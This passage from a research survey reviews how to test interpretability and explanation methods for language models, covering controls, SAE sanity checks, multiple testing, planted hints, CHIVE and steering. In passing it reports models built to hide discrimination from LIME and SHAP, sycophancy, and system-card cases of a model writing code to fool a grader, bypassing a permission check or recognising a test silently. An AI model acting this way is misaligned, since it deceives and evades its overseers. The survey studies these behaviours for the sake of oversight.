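| Bootstrap over prompts | Draw the same number of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the result, about 1,000 times | The middle 95% of the effects includes zero, or different components keep coming first |

Most of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several require no retraining and at most one pass through the model. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

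A control can be too lenient if it ignores which responses share a prompt. Suppose a researcher has 30 responses to each of 20 quarrels, and the model sides with the user in nearly all responses to some quarrels and almost none to others. A probe could score well just by recognising the quarrel. If the researcher shuffles labels among individual responses, a probe trained on the shuffled labels will fail, and the real probe will look impressive by comparison. The researcher should instead swap labels between whole quarrels and test the probe on quarrels it hasn't seen. The bootstrap should also resample whole quarrels, because responses to the same quarrel are not independent.

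Random directions can be a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most directions the model uses, so adding it may do very little. A stricter control uses other SAE features that are active on the same text, or random directions that match the typical variation in the model's activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with partly random ones. An SAE has an encoder, which sets how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. In one version, they fixed the directions at random and trained only the encoder. When they measured how well the best single feature identified a concept such as sentiment, this SAE scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With 73,728 features, some will match a concept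 by chance. On a test of editing facts, the SAE with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the fully trained one scored 0.72 to 0.74, so scores on that test do reflect some of what the SAE learned.

Their most striking result comes from a looser version, in which training could move the random starting directions as long as their cosine similarity to the originals stayed at or above 0.8. That leaves room for a learned part up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. This version matched the trained SAE on editing facts and nearly matched it on how well descriptions predict when a feature is active (0.88 against 0.90). Because its directions were partly learned, this is weaker evidence against SAEs than the result with fixed directions.

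### Testing a thousand features

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 SAE features to see whether each is more active when the model takes the user's side. At the 5% significance level, about 50 will pass by chance even if none is related to the behaviour. Suppose instead that 20 features are related and the test detects 16 of them. About 49 of the other 980 will also pass, so only 16 of the 65 discoveries, about a quarter, are real. Reading the feature descriptions won't reliably identify the false ones, because it's easy to think of a reason why a feature for apologies or family would matter in a quarrel.

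The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it misses many weaker effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

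$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{1000} \times 0.05$$

and accepts that feature and all those before it. The 16th feature on the list needs a p-value of at most 0.0008, which is 16 times as lenient as Bonferroni.

Getting a p-value as small as 0.00005 from the formula above takes 19,999 control runs. Researchers can use fewer runs if they record only the highest score among all 1,000 features after each shuffle of the labels. If the best feature under the real labels beats the best feature from each of 100 shuffles, its p-value is 0.0099, which already accounts for the search across 1,000 features.

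The number of tests should include every layer, prompt set, judge question and prompt edit that the researcher tried, including those dropped. With 10 responses per prompt and the 50-point threshold from the last section, 100 edits that do nothing would produce about four apparent effects. The simplest protection is to choose a feature or edit using one set of prompts and test it once on another.

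### When several explanations fit

A finding can pass all of these controls and still be only one of several explanations that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible sub-network, or circuit, by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logic gates the neurons in each of these circuits could be implementing. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

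Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms with the same kind of swap that Mueller and colleagues used for the carry in addition. Both got a perfect score, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These counts depend partly on the definition, since the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a different explanation. Still, no network had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but they think someone would have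 to show why the problem would disappear in the larger models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example. A network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone produces the correct output, so a circuit with only A, a circuit with only B and a circuit with both all have perfect faithfulness. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules that circuit out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. In a larger model such as GPT-2 small, which has backup heads, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

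People disagree about how much it matters if two explanations fit the evidence equally well. Researchers who want to reverse-engineer a model need to identify the algorithm it actually runs, so such evidence isn't enough for them. Others ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics argued that interventions could activate pathways that are normally dormant, and defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control. Physicists accept a similar situation, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

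The practical view seems right when all the remaining explanations make the same predictions about the cases that matter. Suppose a set of prompts about quarrels always gives the user's side first. "The model sides with the user" and "the model sides with whoever's story comes first" will both fit the replies, and either is good enough for predicting replies to similar prompts. But a developer who wants to fix the behaviour needs to know which explanation is right, and prompts that begin with the other person's side would show this. A researcher who can't run such a test should report both explanations.

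### Scoring explanations without a reference

Another way to choose between explanations is to score them, which doesn't require a correct explanation for comparison. For explanations that highlight words in the input, two common scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, but only 40% confident with the highlighted words deleted. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in confidence, 0.3. *Sufficiency* is the model's confidence when it reads only the highlighted words, minus its confidence on the full text. Higher scores are supposed to indicate a more faithful explanation.

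In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues raised these scores without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to distinguish full reviews, the highlighted words alone, and reviews with those words removed. Full reviews went to the original model, so its predictions and explanations normally stayed the same. For the other two kinds, they bypassed the model and returned whatever confidence gave the best score. For one highlighting method, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With this trick, even words highlighted at random scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it.

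Such a program shows that these scores depend on how a model treats text with words removed, which may tell us little about how it treats normal text, though nobody is likely to build one by accident. MExGen's evaluation also removes parts of the context and has a milder version of this problem. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues also call this shift away from normal inputs a major concern in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. One proposed fix is to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words removed, so that such texts are no longer unusual to it. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one the researcher wanted to explain.

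Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs altogether. They propose three principles for scoring an explanation of a single prediction:

- *Local contextualization*: the score should allow different cases to have different explanations.
- *Model relativism*: it should also allow different models to have different explanations.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: it should not depend on what the model does with unrealistic inputs.

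Their score, AXE, follows these principles for models that classify rows of a table:

1. Take one case and the $n$ features that its explanation ranks as most important.
2. Ignore all other features and find the $k$ most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Use the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for this case.
4. Repeat this for every case, and report the share of correct predictions.

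Suppose a model approves every loan applicant whose income is above the median and ignores age, which is unrelated to income in the data. If the explanation lists income as the important feature, an applicant's nearest neighbours by income nearly always got the same decision, so AXE is close to 1. If it lists age instead, only about half of the nearest neighbours by age got the same decision, so AXE is about 0.5.

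Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that made decisions by race or gender but were designed to fool LIME or SHAP. These two popular methods estimate a feature's importance by varying the input, and the models were designed to conceal the discrimination by behaving differently on the artificial inputs the methods generate. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten models. Two existing scores that also vary the input failed in half of their 20 tests.

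This is a good result against deliberate manipulation, but AXE measures only whether a feature predicts the model's output. In the earlier example, "doctor" and "male" always occur together in the data, so they would get the same AXE score, and on-manifold evaluation rules out testing a female doctor or a male nurse.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues want explanations to reveal when models make similar predictions through different mechanisms (*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, 2026). AXE can't do this for two models that agree on every case in the dataset, because it uses only their predictions.

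AXE also needs a table, which free text doesn't provide. A researcher could make one for the quarrels, with columns for who lied, who started the quarrel and whether the user asked for sympathy. The researcher would also record whether the model usually took the user's side. AXE could then compare explanations that name different columns, but it would miss any cause the researcher hadn't thought to record.

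### Stability and agreement as evidence

If a finding changes when a researcher retrains the tool, it may reflect the tool more than the model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as its reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In one loosely matched pair from another type of SAE, one feature was about medical topics and the other was about mathematical expressions and code.

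Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features, although the features as a whole covered similar parts of the activation space. So the claim that "the model has a flattery feature," if based on one SAE, is less likely to hold after the SAE is retrained than the claim that "a few directions at this layer carry information about flattery."

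Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are right either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of SAE they trained accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

A result can hold up across random seeds and still be misleading. Repeating the sentiment probe experiment with new seeds would have confirmed the probe's accuracy every time. But the probe did about as well on copies of BERT with random weights as on the trained model, so its accuracy wasn't evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment in training.

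Agreement between methods is informative only to the extent that the methods are independent. Rawal and colleagues show that a score based on varying the input can be equivalent to LIME or SHAP if it generates artificial inputs the same way they do. LIME would do well on such a score even when its explanation was wrong.

Disagreement between methods can also be hard to resolve. For one prediction that a patient had diabetes, body mass index counted towards the diagnosis according to LIME and another method, integrated gradients, but against it according to SHAP. AXE gave SHAP the highest score, but this doesn't settle which direction is right, because AXE ignores whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

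Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the model takes the user's side less often when the prompt leaves out the friend's lies, and also when the researcher removes an SAE feature for dishonesty. A clumsy edit to the prompt could explain the first result but not the second. Both results could still have the same hidden cause. For example, users who mention lies may also sound angrier, and the feature may respond to anger.

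## Predicting how the output changes when the prompt changes

A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do on a slightly different prompt. Researchers can test this without a reference answer or a known cause by running the model on the new prompt and checking whether the prediction was right. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps people make such predictions. The idea dates from at least 2017, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to explanations that language models write in free text.

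Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too, and if it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues found real cases. For example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was correct and logical, but it didn't describe how GPT-4 answers such questions.

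To measure this, they had language models write ten related yes/no questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each question from the explanation, or marked the question as one they couldn't infer. *Precision* is the share of inferable questions, $C^*$, on which the reader's inference $h(x')$ matches the model's actual answer $o(x')$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

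A second score, *generality*, is one minus the average similarity between the inferable questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

It isn't always clear whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer to another question. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether a model's explanation that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80 shows how it will answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Chen and colleagues therefore told them to give an answer only if the explanation implied one, using common knowledge to fill in gaps. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49), and most later studies use a model as the reader.

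Precision was about 80%, which isn't high for questions with two possible answers. It also did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate. The test can at least detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

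### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

Precision has no baseline, and a reader might have predicted the same answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much the explanation adds. Their *normalised simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

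If a reader predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

In one study, researchers turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease. A model classified each case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how that model would classify a second real case that differed in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, made these predictions more accurate. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

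Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the model's answers. Even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved using the model's explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this variation instead of treating a single run as conclusive.

The average also hides some very misleading explanations. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

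How much explanations help depends heavily on the reader and the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that they helped both people and models predict answers to yes/no questions. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker predictor model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more without explanations. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to free text. Explanations helped readers predict news summaries, but there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

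Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also has to know what weight the model would give for the bill. So a wrong prediction wouldn't show that the explanation was wrong.

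Models do much worse when they have to supply the counterfactual themselves. If a model predicts that a 60-year-old man is at high risk of heart disease, a doctor might ask the model which changes to the patient's details would make it predict low risk. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked models' answers to such questions by giving the altered case to the model in a fresh conversation. An answer is *valid* if the prediction changes and *minimal* if no smaller edit would have changed the prediction.

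When the models could choose any edit, nearly all their answers were valid but few were useful. For example, o3 had to describe a house it would price above $1.5 million, and 46% of the time it chose the largest house the dataset allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little, and average validity on an income dataset fell from 97% to 36%. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own reaction to each candidate edit raised validity on the house prices only from 21% to 23%.

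The two sets of results are compatible. An explanation that names blood pressure can help a reader guess how the model will classify a similar patient, even if the model can't give the reading that would change its answer. The 2025 study also used older models. Still, when a model generates a counterfactual about itself, it is sensible to run the counterfactual several times before believing it.

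### Planted hints

In many studies, researchers add a known influence to the prompt so they don't have to search for a cause. They add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and run the model with and without it. If the answer changes, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation shouldn't give the hint as the reason.

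*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this setting to train models to write more informative reasoning before they answer. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. The training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. If the reasoning leaves out the hint's influence, the model rewrites it to state that influence and is then trained on the rewritten version.

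In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still answered "no" and was just as sycophantic, but it first wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, which made the sycophancy visible to a reader.

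Hase and Potts score this setting with the *G-mean*, $\sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$. Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the reader identifies as hint-driven, and specificity is the share of other answers that the reader identifies as not hint-driven. Their training hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions about 35% of the time. A reader who never suspected the hint would therefore be right about 65% of the time but have a recall, and so a G-mean, of zero.

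Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also tried a broader setting, in which a model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The reader's accuracy on these questions rose by only about 2 points. However, the two gains are measured with different scores, and Hase and Potts deliberately made the broader questions hard by keeping only those where the reader and the studied model disagreed about the correct answer. The real gap between the settings may therefore be smaller than it appears.

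But other evidence also suggests that good results with hints may not carry over to the broader setting. On two of the four datasets, even the small gain in the broader setting came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training in one setting didn't improve results in the other. Training on ordinary hints didn't even transfer well to hints that argue against an answer, where the G-mean rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary hints.

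A hint is short and conspicuous, and the researcher already knows to ask about it. In a real conversation, dozens of details could have influenced the reply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also note that newer models are less likely to be misled by hints, so hint tests may become less useful as models improve.

### Finding causes nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built CHIVE to produce the same kind of evidence for behaviours that arise naturally. The pipeline has four steps:

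1. *Sample.* The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve tools or system prompts.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses to each prompt, rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3. It also writes the yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
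3. *Investigate.* An Opus agent tests 5–15 edits to the prompt. After each edit it samples 30 new responses and compares the behaviour rate with the original one. It has to test rival explanations as well as its preferred one.
4. *Verify.* A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For the evaluation data, the average of five such scores had to be at least 8.

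The screening step needed the most manual work because a written rubric alone mostly produced dull and repetitive behaviours. A complete investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90.

The function in the earlier random-number example is `randomNum(max, min)`. It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` takes a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, which gives 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9, or made an equivalent mistake. The agent's edits had very different effects:

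| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max` | about 17% |
| Rename only `min` | about 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together bias Gemma toward a range from `min` to `max`, even when it has just traced the arithmetic correctly. The results for `upper` and `lower` support this, since those names also suggest limits. The agent also claimed to have refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful. That claim is too strong because asking for bugs had halved the error, although the request may just have made Gemma check more carefully.

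Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured outcomes as the standard of truth. Using the earlier thresholds of 50 and 15 points, they take up to two true claims (the edit changed the behaviour) and up to two false ones (it didn't) from each investigation. They discard anything in between, such as the 44-point drop from asking for bugs. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing.

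Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. One rejects vague mechanisms, such as a loose association between a story's themes and a character's name. Another checks that an agent can repeat the result from a written description of the edit. The last removes claims based on edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing true and false claims.

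### What the tools added to reading the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit. It estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 points.

In some runs the predictor could also call one tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question about the passage's activations. With the NLA or SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens per call. For each token, the NLA returned a description of the activation, and the SAE returned the labels of the 15 most active features.

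They scored the predictions with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a predictor gives two true claims 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a true and a false claim, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

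No tool helped, and the result was the same with two other predictors:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The researchers also varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still gave no uplift. The tools didn't help on the smaller Qwen3-8B either. They also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 claims, so the filters don't explain the result.

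The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, it changed its yes/no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards predicting no effect. This lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. Overall accuracy went from about 73% to 72%.

Part of the problem is that the tools usually describe the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. A judge found a statement that one caused the other in the NLA outputs for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could get most of the same information from the transcript, and adding the clues to its predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001.

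Individual cases show how the gains and losses cancelled out. When a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA outputs contained nothing about the difference between models that can generate text and those that can't, so the predictor inferred that the edit wouldn't help and correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

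In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the NLA outputs described Gemma as listing famous streamers, so the predictor treated the default as irrelevant and lowered its probability that changing it would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default actually eliminated the behaviour.

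### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, and used the measured result as the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples from investigations by Opus. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 examples from investigations it had conducted on itself, so any improvement couldn't have come from a stronger investigator.

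Both models improved substantially on new investigations and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also got better at recognising the influence of planted hints, although the training data had not targeted hints. This is broader generalisation than Hase and Potts found. However, the models' yes/no answers were sometimes still poor. When a user's stated opinion had changed Qwen3.5-397B's verdict on a moral question, the trained model recognised this only 11% of the time, up from 0%. Its AUROC could still improve a lot because AUROC measures how well a model ranks the cases, and it had learned to rank them.

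Good self-prediction doesn't show that a model can observe its own workings. It might just have learned from the examples how it tends to behave, as another model could. The usual test for *privileged access*, meaning information about a model that only that model has, is to train a second model on the same data and compare their predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. In both cases, the second model predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did.

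Li and colleagues (2026) had found privileged access with the same two models in the hint setting, and Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference. They raise the possibility that a model needs more data before this advantage appears on a more varied task.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also report an advantage from self-knowledge. A model's own explanations gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But those other models had not been trained on examples of the first model's behaviour, so the advantage could come from knowledge that another model could learn from such examples. The test with Qwen and Llama controls for this, so it is the stronger test of introspection, though it covers only two small models.

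Ideally, a model would also name causes that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models to write full explanations of their behaviour. Before training, the explanations didn't help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. These results are less encouraging than those of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, probably because it is easier to explain a classification based on a few listed features than a strange mistake in a long conversation.

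### Is this a fair test of interpretability tools?

The predictor could read activations but not change them, so it could not use steering or activation patching, which may be the most natural ways to test a cause. Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason for this rule. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and editing activations comes close to the same thing. But because of the rule, their result applies only to tools that read activations.

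Nobody knows the highest score that a predictor could achieve without running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict from the transcript and activations, so an AUROC of 0.81 could be close to the limit or far below it. Comparing each tool with the transcript alone doesn't require knowing the limit, but if the transcript alone already scored close to it, even a good tool would have shown little uplift.

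Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to check, rather than as a way to decide which hypothesis is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this view of NLAs and published four cases in which an NLA suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because it had been trained on data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

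Karvonen and colleagues replied with a small experiment. They described each of the four behaviours, without its cause, to two models that predate the NLA paper, and asked for their five best hypotheses. They did this ten times for each behaviour and model. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts in every case, and usually in all 10. They expect that a leading model could nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, identifying the right guess is the harder task, and their evaluation measures how well a method does this.

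This is a reasonable reply, but four cases are very few. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording could have revealed them. The reply also covers only behaviours that someone has already noticed. A tool could still be useful for scanning thousands of transcripts for signs of a problem nobody has thought to look for, and Karvonen and colleagues accept this use.

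A more basic objection is that nobody needs a tool to answer these questions, since anyone who can run the model can test the edit. Karvonen and colleagues agree that a high score is useless in itself and defend the evaluation as a proxy. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions they can't check, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test without saying so. Nobody can measure a tool's accuracy on those questions, so the best alternative is to measure it on similar questions with known answers. If a tool fails on the similar questions, people have less reason to trust it on the ones they can't check.

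How much less depends on how similar the questions are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most CHIVE behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. The system cards that developers publish with new models discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer representation inside the model. These cards also tend to describe what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour.

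But a claim about what a model believes often implies a cause. If a developer reports that a model bypassed a permission check because it believed the bypass was legitimate, the report is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive when they are based on tool outputs.

Samuel Marks, a co-author, gave a personal view in a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Marks thinks the test was fair and became less confident in the tools because of it, but had always expected them to be most useful where experiments on prompts are difficult. For example, it is hard to build a convincing test in which a model has the chance to kill someone. A model might also give answers with flaws that it can detect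 but that are too subtle for people to notice.

Marks also gives an example where a tool could plausibly have helped. A user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, and the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity, but it chose the show in only 4 of 30 responses after the show was moved from first to last in the list. A tool might have revealed that the model was paying unusual attention to the first item. One reader replied that many such behaviours may be simple correlations from the training data, for example because lists of shows often begin with the best one. In that case, there might be little internal reasoning for a tool to find.

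The evaluation doesn't show whether the activations lack the missing causal information or current tools can't extract it. If the activations lack it, researchers will need to study the model's weights or circuits; otherwise, they could train better tools on the CHIVE data. Developers could make their case studies more informative by first recording what someone would conclude from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues note that most system cards don't include this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

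## Changing the model's internals during free generation

The tools in the last section only read activations. To show that part of a model produces a behaviour, a researcher has to change that part, let the model write, and count how often the behaviour still occurs.

Suppose the claim is that a direction in the activations makes a model side with users in quarrels. Ablation removes the direction, for example by setting the activation's value along it to zero, and tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Steering adds more of the direction and tests whether the model then takes sides on prompts where it is normally even-handed. Patching inserts the value from another run, such as one in which the user started the quarrel, and tests whether that value accounts for the difference in behaviour between the two prompts.

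Free text generation complicates patching, steering and ablation. A patched run soon diverges from the run that supplied the activations, so the simplest option is to patch only the prompt tokens. Steering and ablation can continue at every new token, but a small disturbance repeated 300 times can ruin a reply.

### The steps of a test

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four open models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj's order of work is a good guide for a free-text test:

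1. *Choose the contrast.* Collect pairs of answers to the same question, one with the behaviour ($+$) and one without ($-$). The average difference between their activations, $v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$, is the steering direction. This method is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA).
2. *Fix the site and strength.* Steering replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. Use separate questions to choose the layer and the strength $\alpha$. Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then the most effective strength that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit.
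3. *Generate.* Without changing any setting, sample many responses to new prompts with steering, without it, with the opposite sign, and with control directions.
4. *Measure the behaviour rate.* The judge shouldn't know which condition produced a response.
5. *Check coherence and unrelated behaviour.* Look for nonsense and endless replies, and test abilities that played no part in step 2.

Step 2 needs separate data because it searches over many layers and strengths. The effect of Raj's choices on behaviour carried over to new questions. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on the new ones.

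The limits on lost ability held up less well. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings passed both the behaviour test and the benchmark test on new questions, although small samples may explain some of the failures. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Even at that limit, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average on 64 maths problems that were not used in the selection, though the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

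Raj scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering direction did, which is a stricter control than using random directions of equal length. The scaled random directions still had an average effect close to zero on the behaviour.

All of these behaviour scores come from questions with two fixed answers. Raj then ran the chosen settings on 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 4:

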